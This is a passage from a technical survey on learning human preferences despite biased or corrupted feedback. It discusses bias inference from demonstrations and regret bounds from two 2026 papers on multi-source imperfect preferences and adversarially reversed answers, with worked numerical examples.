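Researchers have had some success at learning people's biases when they specify in advance what to look for. Evans and colleagues, cited by Armstrong and Mindermann, infer a person's preferences together with particular biases such as short-sighted planning. Reddy and colleagues estimate what the user believes about how the world works. Hong and colleagues report that estimating these beliefs made the inferred rewards more accurate.

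In 2019, Shah and colleagues tried to learn biases in general, using demonstrations from several similar tasks. Hong and colleagues report that Shah's team found this difficult without prior knowledge. The difficulty is to be expected from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, because we can't tell from demonstrations alone which part of the behaviour is a bias and which is a preference.

Tasks with a known reward can reveal the user's biases. Suppose the robot watches a user reach for a mug that they certainly want to grasp, and their hand always stops 2 cm short. If the user later demonstrates where to put the mug down, the robot can add 2 cm. This works only if the bias carries over to the second task, which the robot can't confirm from that task. Another option is to start with a nearly rational planner as the model of the user and change it only as far as the user's behaviour requires.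 Armstrong and Mindermann call an early attempt at this promising, but it assumes that people are close to rational.

### Guarantees for imperfect preferences

Recent theoretical work assumes a limit on the total size of the user's errors instead of trying to identify them. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, consider a robot that gets answers from M sources, such as several people or automated raters. In each of K rounds, every source compares the robot's latest trajectory with one from a fixed reference policy. A source may be wrong in any direction, and its errors may depend on what happened earlier, but the gaps between its probability of preferring the robot's trajectory and the ideal probability must total at most ω over the K rounds.

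The robot gives less weight to comparisons that could mislead it most. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, its total regret is at most

√(K/M) + ω,

and Shi and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better in the worst case. With 10,000 rounds, 4 sources and ω = 20, the bound is 50 + 20 = 70. With 100 sources it falls to 30, but even an unlimited number of sources couldn't bring it below 20, because they may all be wrong in the same way. A robot that pools the answers and treats them as correct can have a regret of about ω√K, or 2,000 in this example.

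Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, allow for sabotage. An adversary sees each answer and may reverse it, up to C times in K rounds. The robot has to know C, or at least an upper limit on it, and the reward must be linear in d known features. The robot also has a more cautious goal than usual. Instead of the average return over all trajectories, it maximises the average over the worst fraction α of them, which suits a robot that should rarely spill coffee. If the robot knows the transition probabilities, the main terms of its regret bound are

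(d/κ)√(K/α) + dC/(κα).

Here κ is the smallest slope of the curve that turns differences in return into choice probabilities. If the objective counts only the worst 10% of trips instead of all trips, the first term grows about threefold and the penalty for sabotage grows tenfold. A few reversed answers about spills could hide the trips that matter most. The bound also becomes very loose when some comparisons are obvious. For the logistic curve, a difference in return of 6 makes κ about 0.0025, which multiplies both terms by 400. In simulations with four kinds of attack, the method consistently had lower regret than a version that weighted all comparisons equally.

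Shi and colleagues describe earlier methods with guarantees for other kinds of error: randomly reversed answers, a few extreme outliers, or a fixed share of corrupted answers in an existing set of comparisons.

If a user is consistently biased, both of the 2026 budgets must grow in proportion to the number of rounds, K. For example, if a bad viewing angle shifts every answer probability by 5 percentage points, ω reaches 500 after 10,000 rounds. The bound on average regret then never falls below 0.05, just as constant slack keeps the bound above zero in coactive learning. Similarly, if a user answers one question in twenty incorrectly, C must be K/20.

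Errors that fade over time are easier to handle. Abdel Sadek and colleagues extend their guarantee for observing a no-regret learner to tasks with several states. If the learner's total loss is at most f(T), the bound on the observer's loss rises only from f(T) + 1 to f(T) plus the number of states.
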